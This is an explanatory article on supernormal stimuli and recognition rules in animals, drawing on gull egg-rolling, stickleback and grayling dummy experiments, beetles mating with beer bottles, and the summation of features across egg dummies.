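# Supernormal stimuli and peak shift in animal recognition rules

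## Recognition rules and how they are tested

Some animals respond more strongly to an exaggerated imitation than to the natural object it imitates. Biologists call such an imitation a supernormal stimulus. Psychologists have found a related effect, called peak shift, in learning experiments. For example, an animal learns that one colour brings food and a neighbouring colour does not, and then responds most to a third colour, which lies beyond the rewarded one on the side away from the unrewarded one. Both effects are unusual, and both are easier to understand in light of how recognition normally works.

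An animal has to judge from a few cues whether something is an egg, a parent or a mate. For example, a gull that finds an object just outside its nest can roll it in or leave it. The gull needs to know whether the object holds its own chick, but it can see only cues such as outline, size, colour and speckling. Its *recognition rule* for this task is whatever in the gull turns these cues into a stronger or weaker tendency to roll. The term applies whether the bird inherited the rule, learned it, or did some of each. It also applies to machines such as trained image classifiers.

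Wild gulls sometimes mistake pebbles for eggs. For *Foreign Objects in Bird Nests* (1985), Conover searched several thousand nests of ring-billed and California gulls in the north-western United States and found smooth, round foreign objects, mostly pebbles, in up to a tenth of the nests in some colonies. The pebbles were closer to a gull's egg in length and width than pebbles picked at random from the ground nearby, though they were flatter than an egg. Conover then placed some of the pebbles, and some eggs, 5 to 15 centimetres outside the nest. Within twelve hours ring-billed gulls had rolled back 8 of 20 pebbles and 67% of 57 eggs, a difference that could be due to chance in samples this small. He also removed all the eggs from 23 nests. Four days later, gulls were still incubating 8 of the 11 nests that held only pebbles and none of the 12 empty nests.

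Conover concluded that gulls keep pebbles in their nests because they mistake them for eggs. The gulls may instead recognise the pebbles and keep them because a fuller nest helps them sit steadily. Pebbles turned up more often in nests with one or two eggs than in nests with three, which fits this explanation. But if it were right, gulls on sand or bare rock should fetch stones from further off, and only 2 of 967 ring-billed gull nests there contained one. Conover acknowledged that mistaking pebbles for eggs does not explain the clutch-size pattern.

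### A score and a threshold

In the simplest description of the gull's decision, a rule gives each object a score, and the gull rolls in any object that scores above a threshold. This description is useful even if nobody finds a single quantity in the gull's brain that corresponds to the score. The score can be just a ranking, which is how *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 1999) treats it. A stimulus that ranks higher draws a stronger response, but the ranking doesn't specify how much stronger.

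Signal detection theory makes the errors explicit. *How honey bees make fast and accurate decisions* applies it to bees that must accept or reject a signal, and it carries over to the gull directly. Suppose that eggs produce a spread of scores and pebbles produce another, two bell curves of equal width, with the egg curve higher up the scale. Where the curves overlap, no threshold avoids every mistake. Two numbers then describe the bird. Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in units of their spread:

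d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false positive rate)

Here a hit is an egg rolled in, a false positive is a pebble rolled in, and Z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The second number gives the position of the threshold:

c = −[Z(hit rate) + Z(false positive rate)] / 2

At c = 0 the threshold is midway between the curves, and a negative c means the bird is lenient. Conover's ring-billed gulls, which accepted 67% of eggs and 40% of pebbles, have a d′ of about 0.7 and a c of about −0.1, so the curves overlap heavily. These estimates are rough. The calculation counts eggs the gull never noticed as rejected, and the pebbles were an unusually hard test because every one had already ended up in a nest.

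Leniency is probably the right policy for a gull because, as Conover points out, a pebble in the nest does little harm, while leaving an egg outside means losing a chick. Cuckoos lay in the nests of reed warblers, so a warbler that accepts too much may raise a cuckoo. *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?* reports that the warblers threw out most poor imitations even before they had laid any eggs, yet accepted every egg of their own species. One explanation is that they compare eggs with a remembered or inherited template. Another is that their threshold favours acceptance when they are unsure, because rejecting their own egg would be the worse mistake. The two may well work together.

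### Key stimuli and the training range

An animal's recognition rules ignore much of what it can see. The Dutch zoologist Niko Tinbergen collected the early evidence in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (1948). Gulls will incubate many objects that are not eggs, provided they are rounded. Male sticklebacks, small fish that turn red underneath in spring, attack crude models with a red belly far more than accurate models without one. A feature or set of features that is enough to trigger a behaviour in this way is called a *key stimulus*, or in Tinbergen's term a "sign stimulus". The older literature also uses "releaser", though strictly that word covered only structures and movements that had evolved to send such signals, so a pebble's roundness could be a key stimulus without being a releaser.

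A key stimulus is often a relation between parts. Red on a model stickleback's back is a much weaker stimulus than red on its belly. Young thrushes stretch their gaping mouths towards the parent's head. When a 1-centimetre and a 3-centimetre "head" were both attached to a 4-centimetre cardboard body, the thrushes preferred to gape at the smaller one, but on an 8-centimetre body they preferred the larger. Whether enlarging the head exaggerates the stimulus therefore depends on the size of the body.

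The *training range* of a rule is the set of stimuli that shaped it, whether through evolution, learning or machine training. For the gull, this means the eggs that earlier generations rolled in or lost, the eggs this bird has sat on, and presumably the stones and litter around them. Egg-sized pebbles lie near the edge of that range, and a melon-sized, egg-shaped object lies well outside it. The boundary is hard to draw for a wild animal because nobody has a record of what its ancestors encountered. This is one reason theorists like laboratory data, since the experimenter knows at least what the animal has learned in the laboratory.

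### How a dummy experiment works

To find out which features an animal responds to, an experimenter shows it a *dummy*, an artificial object that stands in for the natural one. Real eggs, for example, differ from one another in many ways at once, so the experimenter makes dummy eggs that differ in only one feature and counts the responses to each.

This is harder than it sounds, and Tinbergen's example of how it goes wrong is instructive. M. Leiner had found that female sticklebacks would still follow and mate with males under red light, where the male's red belly does not show up, and concluded that the belly did nothing. Tinbergen's answer was that features and internal motivation add up towards one threshold:

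e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + i ≥ threshold

where each e is the contribution of an external feature and i is motivation. Some invented numbers show the problem. Let the threshold be 10, the male's zigzag dance worth 5, his belly 4, everything else about him 3, and the female's motivation 3. The total is 15. Without the belly it is 11, and she still responds. If her motivation drops to 1, the totals become 13 and 9, and now the belly decides the matter. So a response in the absence of a feature is no evidence that the feature is idle. The experimenter has to compare responses with and without it, and to do so with moderately motivated animals and rather poor dummies, so that the total lies close to the threshold. A very highly motivated animal responds to good and bad dummies alike and seems unable to tell them apart.

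The order in which dummies are presented can also affect the results. A male stickleback that has just fought a dummy stays readier to fight for several minutes, so a weak dummy gets a stronger response if it follows a strong one. To reduce this effect, Tinbergen used rest periods, an irregular order, and alternating models of males and females, since arousing either the aggressive or the sexual drive weakens the other. Repeated testing can also have longer-lasting effects. The animal may habituate, which means that its response wanes as the stimulus grows familiar, or it may learn something about the dummies. Randomizing the order spreads such effects over all the dummies, and recording trial numbers lets the experimenter estimate them.

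Offering two dummies side by side can mislead, because the animal may respond to whichever it sees first. One stimulus may also change the animal's response to the other, as Tinbergen's work with grayling butterflies suggests. The males carry scent organs on their wings. Females accepted normal and scentless males equally often when both were around them together. When he presented the two kinds in turn, normal males did markedly better, although the number of tests was small. His explanation was that the scent raises a female's general readiness to mate without directing her to its owner, so a scentless male can benefit from a rival's courtship.

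A dummy test identifies the rule behind one response, but that rule may be a poor guide to what the animal can sense. Male graylings chase paper butterflies of any colour with equal vigour, and Tinbergen long believed the species was colour-blind. When feeding, however, the same males strongly prefer yellow and blue.

Modern versions of the method can vary a feature in small steps. In *The limits of egg recognition*, Hauber, Winnicki and colleagues (2021) tested American robins, which throw out the eggs that cowbirds lay in their nests. The researchers printed plastic eggs and painted them robin blue. In one series the eggs narrowed from 17.1 millimetres to 3.1. In the other they kept the same length and width but had progressively longer flat panels with sharp edges. Each nest received one to four models in random order, and a model that was gone after a day counted as rejected. Robins rejected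 only 1 of 15 ordinary egg-shaped controls. As the models narrowed, robins went from accepting them to mostly rejecting them, and the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to locate the change. Rejection also rose with trial number in this series, so the birds' recent experience mattered. The narrower models were also lighter and smaller in volume, which might have made them easier to remove, and the design cannot separate that effect from the effect of shape.

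This kind of curve, which plots response strength against distance from a familiar stimulus along one dimension, is called a *generalization gradient*. Its width shows how far the response carries over to new stimuli. *Odour generalisation and detection dog training* describes a trade-off in which a broad curve means much generalization and a narrow one means sharp discrimination.

### Two traditions, one puzzle

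Dummy experiments developed within ethology, the biological study of behaviour, which in its early decades concentrated on inherited behaviour. Its two best-known founders were Konrad Lorenz, who proposed theories largely from watching animals, and Niko Tinbergen. According to Burkhardt's *Niko Tinbergen* (2009), Tinbergen's analytical and experimental talent complemented Lorenz's more intuitive theorizing. They shared the 1973 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine with Karl von Frisch, who had decoded the dance of the honey bee.

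Generalization gradients come mainly from a separate tradition, psychology laboratory studies of discrimination learning, in which the experimenter establishes the recognition rule through training. A pigeon receives food for responding to one stimulus, S+, but not to another, S−, and the experimenter then tests it with a range of new stimuli without further training. In an experiment by H. M. Jenkins and R. H. Harrison, which Ghirlanda and Enquist re-examine, the S+ was a 1,000-hertz tone and the S− was silence. Responding peaked near 1,000 hertz and fell on both sides, until tones far from that frequency drew no more responses than silence.

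Ethologists and psychologists had little to do with each other for a long time. Timberlake (2001), in *Integrating niche-related and general process approaches in the study of learning*, describes nearly a century of division between researchers who tie learning to a species' way of life and researchers who look for general laws. Ethologists traditionally held that inherited and learned responses depend on different mechanisms, and psychologists mostly ignored the inherited ones. But Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, reviewed work on insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, and found much the same gradients whether the response was learned or inherited. They distinguish two shapes of gradient. When a change rearranges a constant amount of stimulation, as a change of colour roughly does, the gradient peaks close to the familiar stimulus. When it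 adds stimulation, as a louder sound does, the gradient often keeps rising.

Ethologists and psychologists both found that animals do not always respond most strongly to the familiar stimulus. In ethology, gulls preferred oversized eggs to their own, and *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (Ross-Smith, 2009) describes chicks that peck faster at a thin red rod with white stripes than at a parent's bill. In psychology, H. M. Hanson's pigeons responded most to a colour that had never earned them food. In *Asymmetrical Generalization of Length in the Rat*, rats learned to approach a panel of one length and then spent more time near a panel twice as long.

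Whether a robin rejects an egg depends on the direction in which the egg's colour differs from that of its own eggs, which a measure of the size of the difference would miss. *Egg discrimination along a gradient of natural variation in eggshell coloration* reports that robins rejected about 78% of eggs browner than their own and 0.4% of eggs that were more blue-green. This contradicts the theory that an animal responds to things according to how much they resemble what it knows. Ghirlanda and Enquist point out that supernormal stimuli should not exist on that theory either, because nothing can resemble the familiar stimulus more than the stimulus itself, so any change should weaken the response.

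A rule that favours one direction, such as accepting any egg that is blue enough, works as long as an animal meets only stimuli from the training range. A robin's nest never contains an extremely blue egg, so natural selection has had no occasion to correct how robins would respond to one. There are hints that rules become vaguer outside the training range. Neither the robins' rejections nor those of blackbirds in the same study varied predictably along a second gradient, of artificial egg colours. Hauber and colleagues found a shallower response to sharp-edged eggs than to narrow ones, and the effect of the edges was no longer statistically significant without the controls, which came from an earlier season. They suggest that selection may never have tuned robins to notice corners, because robins never meet eggs that have them. But vagueness cannot explain why rats favour the longer panel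 and chicks favour the striped rod. For inherited and learned rules alike, the general question is how an animal responds to a stimulus unlike any that shaped its rule.

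## What counts as a supernormal stimulus

Animals usually respond less to a strange version of a familiar object, as the robins did to narrow eggs. Ross-Smith defines the supernormal response as the exception, in which changing a natural stimulus makes the animal respond more strongly. *An Attempt to Explain Visual Aesthetic Appreciation* defines it in evolutionary terms, as a response stronger than the one to "the natural stimuli for which the response evolved".

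Both definitions leave open how different the new stimulus has to be. This matters because natural objects vary. If male butterflies prefer large females, then an unusually large female is still just an attractive female. A supernormal stimulus should therefore also lie outside the natural range. Suppose that a feature such as size runs from a to b in nature, and write r(x) for the strength of some response to an object of size x. A dummy of size x is supernormal for that response if

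x < a or x > b, and r(x) > r(n)

where n is the size of the natural object that serves as the comparison. An experimenter therefore has to specify a natural object, a response and a feature along which the dummy departs from nature, and then has to show that the inequality holds.

### How a claim can fail

Tests for supernormal stimuli should include the natural object, even though comparing two dummies is more convenient. An exaggerated dummy can beat a plain one and still do worse than a live animal. Freeman (1998), in *Butterflies as Signal Receivers*, set out paper models painted with orange watercolour for wild male silver-washed fritillaries, which are large orange woodland butterflies, and none responded. Another paper model that attracted a few males would have done better than these, but might have been far less attractive than a real female. Comparisons between dummies can still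 support the narrower claim that exaggerating one feature beyond its natural value strengthens the response when everything else stays the same.

Whether a stimulus counts as supernormal can depend on which response is measured. Freeman also pinned a dead male fritillary and a dead female 50 centimetres apart and recorded which one passing males approached. Males made 24 approaches to the male and 8 to the female. Male fritillaries are a brighter orange than females, and bright orange attracts males, so by this measure a male looks like a supernormal female, though Freeman notes that some of the approaches may have been aggressive. But only 4 of the 24 approaches to the male ended in a landing, compared with 6 of the 8 to the female, probably because the female's scent becomes the main cue at close range.

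Some exaggerated dummies aren't exaggerated enough to count as supernormal stimuli. *Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions* describes a cichlid fish that lives in empty snail shells. The researchers printed replica shells with features up to three standard deviations above the average, and the most common pattern was a preference that kept rising up to the most extreme replica. If shell sizes follow a bell curve, about one natural shell in 740 is that far above average on any single measure, so a fish could encounter one. The researchers therefore left the formal test of supernormal preference to future studies with more extreme shells.

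An exaggerated stimulus does not always draw a stronger response. Ross-Smith lists the cuckoo chick as a natural supernormal stimulus, since its big coloured gape and intense begging seem to stimulate foster parents more than their own chicks do. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* reports a playback test of this idea on barn swallows, which cuckoos seldom use as hosts. Cuckoo calls did not make the parents bring more food. Male swallows brought less, and females brought less when the calls came from cuckoos that reed warblers had raised. The calls are therefore not supernormal for swallows, but they may be for reed warblers, because a stimulus is supernormal only for a particular animal and response.

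### Conspicuousness, novelty and mimicry

A dummy may draw more responses only because more animals notice it. If ten males notice a bright disc and five approach it, while three notice a drab disc and all three approach it, the bright disc draws more approaches even though males that notice the drab disc are more likely to approach. One remedy is to look at what animals do after they notice the object. Male fruit flies start chasing high-contrast black targets as often as grey ones, but they give up on the black ones sooner.

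Novelty can also temporarily raise a response. Ross-Smith changed how much ultraviolet light the red spot on a gull's bill reflected, raising it on one head with suncream and lowering it on another with paint. Over two days, chicks pecked about 22 times in half a minute at each altered head and about 17 times at the unaltered one. If chicks preferred ultraviolet, they should have pecked less at the painted head than at the unaltered one. The increase in both directions suggests, as Ross-Smith concludes, that they were reacting to the oddity of the spots. The effect also disappeared on the second day, when pecking in general had fallen by half. However, there was only one head of each type, so other differences between the heads could also explain the result. A claim of supernormality is therefore safer when the response rises only if the stimulus is changed in one direction, and when the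 increase persists over repeated testing.

Mimicry differs more fundamentally because its definition depends on who benefits from the resemblance. Freeman quotes the biologist R. I. Vane-Wright's definition of a mimic as a living organism that simulates the signals of another living organism and benefits because a third mistakes it for the second. A mimic can succeed without drawing a stronger response than its model, though it could also be supernormal, as biologists suspected of the cuckoo chick. A beer bottle can't be a mimic, however closely it resembles a beetle, because it is not alive and gains nothing.

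### Beetles and beer bottles

*Beetles on the Bottle* (Gwynne and Rentz, 1983) describes male Australian jewel beetles trying to mate with beer bottles. WGBH's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013) quotes the counts. Near Dongara in Western Australia, the researchers found a male clinging to the base of a "stubbie", a squat golden-brown bottle. Two of the three other stubbies they found also had males on them. They then placed four stubbies on open ground where flying males could see them. Two of these bottles attracted beetles within half an hour, and six males mounted the stubbies in total. None left until the researchers removed it, and one held on even while ants bit its everted genitals.

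Some bottles attracted no beetles. One of the four stubbies found by chance had none on it, and after half an hour two of the four in the test had none either. A discarded wine bottle also attracted none.

The bottles were long dry and the males ignored the necks, so beer was not what attracted them. Gwynne and Rentz suggested two causes, the colour of the glass and the reflection of light from small bumps on it. Female jewel beetles are also golden brown and have dimpled wing cases. They are much larger than the males. According to Australian Geographic's *Australia’s beer-loving jewel beetle*, they cannot fly, so males search for them from a metre or two above the ground. The bottles are larger still, so their size may also attract the males.

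Males mount these bottles and stay on them, but the reason can only be inferred, because a stubbie differs from a female in size, shade, shine and texture, and every stubbie in the test had much the same combination. The wine bottle doesn't help much, since there was only one and wine bottles differ from stubbies in several ways. Separating the cues would require testing smooth brown stubbies, bumpy green ones and pieces of brown glass the size of a female. The bumps may not be essential, since male jewel beetles in Western Australia have also shown interest in fluorescent orange safety clothing.

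The evidence does not show that the bottles are supernormal under the definition above. The four-bottle test did not include a female, so it cannot show that males prefer bottles to females. The best hint that they do is that the males would not let go of the bottles. But a male presumably leaves a real female when mating is over, and mating with a bottle never reaches that point. He may stay on the bottle for that reason, even if it was no more exciting than a female to begin with.

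A fair comparison between a bottle and a female would be hard to set up. Bellamy and Weir (2008), in *The reinstatement of Julodimorpha saundersii Thomson 1879*, cite a colleague's report that males fly to females that sit in foliage and release pheromones (chemical signals). A dead, scentless female might therefore be too weak a stimulus to compare with the bottle, while a live one would add scent as an extra cue. Bellamy and Weir also restored *J. saundersii* as a separate species, after catalogues had merged it with *J. bakewellii* since 1892. Gwynne and Rentz used the combined name, *J. bakewellii*, for their beetles, so anyone repeating the test would have to check that the females and males belonged to the same species.

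"Supernormal" is a reasonable guess for the bottles, but the observations show only that a stubbie has enough of the key stimuli to set off mating. Later retellings still lack the comparison needed to show more. Van Den Berg (2021), in *This beetle's misplaced affection has deadly consequences*, shows four beetles on one brown bottle at Shark Bay, also in Western Australia, under a caption that calls their drive "supernormal", but the photograph doesn't provide that comparison either.

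### Harm and evolutionary traps

According to WGBH, males spent hours on the bottles, often died in the sun and left no offspring, until the brewers learned of the effect on the population and removed the bumps. The part about the brewers also circulates as a rumour in Western Australia. The only harm Gwynne and Rentz saw was ants attacking one male, plus any time the others lost. They observed six males on a few bottles, which is too few to show what happened to a population.

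WGBH calls the bottles an *evolutionary trap*. *The evolution of personality disorders* explains the idea under the related name "ecological trap". An animal relies on a cue that used to improve its survival or reproduction, but after a sudden change in the environment the same cue leads it into harm. For example, some insects lay their eggs on asphalt instead of on a pond. Relying on resemblance can also help an animal. *Comparative cognition for conservationists* points out that animals often recognise a new predator because it looks like an old one, and presents the jewel beetles as a case where the same process of categorising goes wrong.

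An evolutionary trap must harm the animal, but the animal need not respond more strongly than it would to the natural object. *Evolution of the polycrisis* gives the example of island species that respond naively to introduced predators. An island bird that fails to flee from a cat may die, even though no exaggerated stimulus is involved. Conversely, the rats that lingered by an overlong panel were not harmed by their preference, so harm is not part of the definition of a supernormal stimulus.

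Seabirds that eat plastic show why supernormal stimuli are worth distinguishing from traps. *The evolution of personality disorders* describes the birds as choosing floating plastic over fish, while *Evolution of the polycrisis* describes them as unable to tell the cues of plastic from those of plankton. Plastic is a trap under both descriptions, but it would be supernormal only under the first, because a bird that can't tell the two apart should take them equally readily. The descriptions may fit different species. Researchers can decide between them for any one species by offering plastic and natural food in known proportions, making them equally easy to find, and counting what the birds take.

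### Where the preference stops

D. Magnus's (1958) experiments on silver-washed fritillaries fit the definition better than the beetle observations, because he varied one feature at a time. Freeman describes them in English. Magnus moved models through the field on a rotating arm and recorded the responses of wild males. The males preferred larger models to smaller ones, whatever the shape, and orange models to those of other colours. Exaggeration did not always make a model more attractive. A model without black markings did no better than one with the normal female pattern, and a model with coarser, denser black markings did worse.

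Males always preferred the faster of the flutter rates on offer, up to the machine's maximum of 40 cycles a second. Butterflies of this size typically beat their wings around ten times a second, so 40 is well outside the natural range. Magnus then built a second device that spun a model about its axis instead of imitating a wingbeat. Attraction kept rising up to 50 revolutions a second, and above that rate the males lost interest. A flat model that is orange on both sides flashes twice in each turn, so 50 revolutions a second could mean about 100 flashes a second.

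Magnus assumed that he had reached the males' flicker fusion frequency, the rate above which separate flashes blur into steady light. If he was right, the males stopped being attracted to very fast flutter because they could no longer see it as flutter, and the recognition rule itself may have had no upper limit. Measuring the fusion rate separately, for example from the electrical response of the eye, would show whether it matches the rate at which attraction ends. Skippers, a different family of butterflies, kept approaching the apparatus even when it spun very fast, and many died when they hit it.

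In experiments published in 1942, Tinbergen and his colleagues showed male grayling butterflies dummy females in different shades of grey. Ghirlanda and Enquist report that darker dummies drew more pursuit flights, all the way to black, the darkest shade possible. Female graylings are brown, so the males' preference extended past the female's own shade, which makes the darkest dummies look supernormal. Ghirlanda and Enquist give the ranking without the counts, so the size of the advantage is unclear. The darker dummies may also have drawn more flights because they were easier to see, since a dark object stands out against bright sky or pale sand. Showing the same dummies against a dark background would help to settle this, because an advantage that came only from visibility should then shrink or reverse.

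Ghirlanda and Enquist treat the grayling result as another gradient that keeps rising with intensity, except that the scale runs from light to dark. But preference does not always keep rising with intensity or speed. Male green bottle flies are most attracted to light that flickers 178 times a second, the rate at which a young female's wings flash in flight, and less attracted to light that flickers 110, 250 or 290 times a second. Their preference peaks at the natural rate, so a faster flicker isn't supernormal for them.

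Ross-Smith accordingly describes supernormal preferences as directional but not necessarily open-ended. A few dummies can show the direction of a preference, but finding where it ends takes a wide range of them. If Magnus had used only his first machine, he would have found that the faster stimulus was always preferred.

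## Dummy eggs and the adding up of features

Gulls and other ground-nesting birds roll stray eggs back into the nest. The behaviour suits dummy experiments because it starts when the bird sees the egg, before touch or warmth can play a part, and because the result is easy to score. Lorenz and Tinbergen's *Taxis and instinctive behaviour pattern in egg-rolling by the Greylag goose* (1938) analyses it in the greylag goose. The goose reaches over the egg, hooks its bill behind it and pulls it towards the nest. Once the sight of an egg has set off this movement, the goose completes it even if the egg slips off to one side.

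Geese will also try to retrieve a gigantic egg, but calling it a supernormal stimulus, as textbooks often do, requires a comparison with the natural object, as with the beetles' bottles. Tinbergen made this comparison with oystercatchers, which are black-and-white shorebirds. He offered them an egg the size of their own, one the size of a herring gull's and one twice as long as a herring gull's. They usually chose the largest, which was about two and a half times as long as their own.

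Features other than size also work this way. Otto Koehler and A. Zagarus gave ringed plovers, small shorebirds that nest on sand and gravel, a choice between normal eggs, which have dark brown speckles on light brown, and dummies with black speckles on white. Ghirlanda and Enquist report that the plovers preferred the dummies. But Koehler and Zagarus tried no other dummies, and theirs differed from the real egg in both speckle color and background color. Two more dummies, one with black speckles on light brown and one with dark brown speckles on white, would have shown whether the birds preferred darker speckles, a paler shell or both. The 1937 paper was a preliminary report, according to Laven (1940), and covered the first full summer of observations.

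### Two dummies on the rim

Gerard Baerends, a student of Tinbergen's, and his group at Groningen in the Netherlands did the most thorough work on egg dummies. Ruwet (1999), in *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)*, counts twelve breeding seasons of their work on herring gulls between 1951 and 1974, following Tinbergen's studies of the species from 1935 to 1949. The University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs* describes about two hundred fake eggs, some giant or square, which Baerends and his students took to a colony on the island of Terschelling. Baerends and R. H. Drent published the results in 1982 as a 400-page monograph, *The Herring Gull and its Egg. Part II*. The psychologist Juan Delius (1984) reviewed it, summarizing its findings and listing its weak points.

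In the basic test, the researchers placed two dummies on the rim of a gull's nest and watched which one the bird retrieved. Swapping the dummies' positions and testing again reduces the risk that the bird is just taking the one it sees first. Noble and Lehrman did this with a related species in New Jersey for *Egg Recognition by the Laughing Gull* (1940). The Groningen group chose its tests one at a time, which it called playing chess with the gulls, instead of running a fixed set of comparisons on every bird.

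The dummies in Baerends and Drent's size series ranged from half to twice the length of a normal egg, a 64-fold range in volume. The gulls were more likely to retrieve larger dummies, but they also had a weaker preference for dummies of normal size. Baerends and Drent attributed this second preference to fear, because the gulls' behaviour suggested that the larger dummies alarmed them.

An invented example shows how fear could produce this pattern. Suppose a dummy's attraction is 4 at normal size, 5 when it is 25% longer and 8 when it is 50% longer, but any dummy clearly bigger than an egg loses 2 points because it frightens the bird. The net scores are 4, 3 and 6, which gives a small peak at normal size and then a renewed rise. If fear grew faster than attraction, the only peak would be at normal size, and a gull with a strong underlying attraction to large eggs would seem to prefer normal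 ones.

Familiarity is another possible cause of the peak. When the researchers made gulls incubate peculiar dummies, the birds later preferred to retrieve dummies of that kind, unless this conflicted with a strong spontaneous preference. Every nesting gull has sat on eggs of normal size, so it may favour them for the same reason. If familiarity is the cause, a gull that has incubated large eggs should shift its peak upwards. If fear is the cause, signs of alarm should accompany the dip, and both should fade as the gull gets used to seeing big dummies near the nest. Incubating large eggs would change both familiarity and fear, so the test for fear needs dummies that the gull sees but never sits on.

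Dummies that were too broad or too long for their size did slightly worse than normally proportioned ones, and cylinders and prisms did worse still, but the gulls would retrieve and incubate even these. Among background colours, green did best, followed by brown, yellow, blue and red. This order doesn't match what gulls see in their nests. Brown, which is close to the most common background of real eggs, came second, and blue, which occasionally occurs in real eggs, came below yellow. Gulls also retrieved a dummy more readily if it had a lighter background, darker speckles, or speckles that were smaller and more numerous. Ghirlanda and Enquist report that gulls consistently chose the lighter of two grey dummies but didn't reliably prefer white.

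The researchers then combined several of these improvements in one dummy. It was one and a half times as long as a real egg, with normal proportions and dense, dark speckling on a green background. It was clearly more effective than real eggs. That makes it a supernormal stimulus, since its size, at least, lies well outside the natural range.

### Stimulus summation

Baerends and Drent also tested dummies that varied in size, shape, colour and speckling together, and the results suggested that each feature contributed separately. In *stimulus summation*, separate features add their effects on a response, so more of one can make up for less of another. The threshold rule for sticklebacks already relied on this idea. Tinbergen credits it to Alfred Seitz, who found in 1940 that the strength of a cichlid fish's response depended on how many key stimuli a dummy had, not which ones. Tinbergen saw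 the same in his grayling butterflies. Males seldom pursued a gliding white model, and he could improve it equally well by painting it dark or making it flutter. He compared the process to all the stimuli flowing into a reservoir, where only the level matters.

For a gull's egg, the rule would be

V = v(size) + v(shape) + v(colour) + v(speckling)

where V is the object's total score and each v is the contribution of one feature. The scores below are invented, with fear already subtracted from the size column.

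| Object | Size | Shape | Colour | Speckling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical real egg | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Best real egg in the colony | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| Plain red dummy, normal size | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Large brown cylinder, typical speckling | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Green dummy, dense speckling, normal size | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 15 |
| Green dummy, dense speckling, large | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 17 |

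The large cylinder scores the same as a typical egg because its size makes up for its shape. The last dummy scores higher than every egg in the colony, although no gull has ever encountered anything like it. The rule scores each feature on its own scale and adds the scores, without using the typical egg as a target. The total is therefore highest when every feature is at the top of its scale, whether or not any real egg has that combination.

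Each feature of a real egg stays within the natural range, and a real egg seldom has the best value of every feature at once. An artificial egg can therefore be a stronger stimulus than a real one if it exaggerates one feature, or if it combines values that each occur in nature but seldom together. With several features, "outside the natural range" has to include unnatural combinations as well as unnatural sizes or colours.

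Choices between dummies can't show whether gulls add the values of features or multiply them. These choices show only which dummy scores higher, and a rule that multiplies positive values ranks the dummies exactly as a rule that adds the logarithms of those values does. Adding does require the features to be independent, so if green beats brown on small plain dummies, it must also beat brown on large speckled ones. The trade-offs between features should also stay the same. If gulls are indifferent between a speckled brown dummy and a plain brown one that is a fifth longer, the same extra length should make up for missing speckles on a green dummy or a cylinder.

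Some recognition rules fail this test. The young thrushes gaped at the smaller of two heads on a small body but at the larger one on a big body. They could not have been adding a score for head size to a score for body size, because that rule would favour the same head both times. They could still have been adding scores for other features to a score for the *ratio* of head to body. Likewise, overall size and shape may be independent features for a gull, but length and breadth probably are not, since a longer egg needs to be broader to keep its proportions. So whether features "add" depends partly on how the experimenter divides up the stimulus.

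Noble and Lehrman's laughing gulls made a similar trade-off, but between an egg's colour and its location. In all five tests, gulls with normal eggs at their usual nest site ignored a second nest with eggs 30 to 45 centimetres away. The researchers then coloured the eggs at the usual site and put normal eggs in a nest 30 to 80 centimetres away. By their count, only two birds in eight tests sat on the coloured eggs without first trying the normal ones. Several went back and forth between the nests, and one settled on its red eggs only after two hours. The familiar site still attracted these birds, but the wrong colour cancelled much of its advantage. The researchers did not measure the two effects on a common scale, so the result fits summation but does not test it closely.

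### Weak points in the gull data

Delius thought the sequential method might well be better than mass screening, but he complained that the monograph doesn't explain its rules well enough for anyone else to follow them. The published test protocols suggested to him "a good deal of arbitrariness". If experimenters choose each comparison based on the last one, their expectations can influence which dummies are tested again. Still, Delius thought that good ethologists usually do better than standard methods, which may be true but is hard to check.

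He also suggested feeding the data into a scaling program, which would look for the set of scores that best reproduces all the choices. A common form of scaling assumes that a gull picks dummy A over dummy B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

Two dummies with equal scores are then equally likely to be chosen, and a dummy with a one-point lead is chosen about 73% of the time. If scores for size, shape, colour and speckling, added together, predicted the choices as well as a separate score for every dummy, that would be good evidence for summation.

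The colour results are hard to interpret because the monograph describes real eggs on a set of colour scales but doesn't place the dummies' paints on those scales. A reader can't tell how far the green dummy lay from the greenest real egg, or whether the brown one matched any real egg. Green may therefore exaggerate something in natural eggs, or it may be unlike anything in them. The size results don't have this problem, because the winning dummy was clearly larger than any herring gull's egg.

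Delius's other puzzle was that the standard dummies, which the group had made to imitate real eggs, did not work as well as real eggs, and the monograph doesn't adequately explain why. Noble and Lehrman made plaster eggs of the right size and painted them to match real ones closely, but laughing gulls chose the normal eggs in all six tests. They suspected that texture, some quality of the colour, or smell was responsible. This disadvantage strengthens the case for the supernormal green egg, which won despite being a dummy. In the invented table, taking 2 points off every dummy leaves the large green one ahead of the best real egg, by 15 to 13, while the normal-sized green one only ties. The disadvantage also makes a dummy's loss to a real egg harder to interpret, because the cause may be unrelated to the feature under test.

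Accounts also differ on whether colour matters. Tinbergen and H. L. Booy reported in 1937 that blue, yellow, black and white eggs triggered incubation in herring gulls equally well, and that only red was different. According to the University of Groningen's page, the gulls cared little about dots and not at all about colour, only about shape and size. The published data contradict this, since colour and speckling both changed which dummy the gulls retrieved, and the worst colours made some birds break off incubation. Tinbergen and Booy's result is easier to reconcile with the monograph, because a strongly motivated gull may accept several colours that it would still rank in a choice test.

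Tinbergen gave a herring gull a red egg of normal size and shape. The gull kept starting to sit down, then stopping to peck at the egg. If it did manage to sit, it settled, since it could now feel the egg and the colour no longer mattered. Summation would give red a low value, but the egg appeared to set off two competing responses, much as the largest dummies both attracted and frightened gulls. A single total can predict which dummy a gull will retrieve, but it doesn't describe what holds the gull back.

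### Why selection leaves the preference alone

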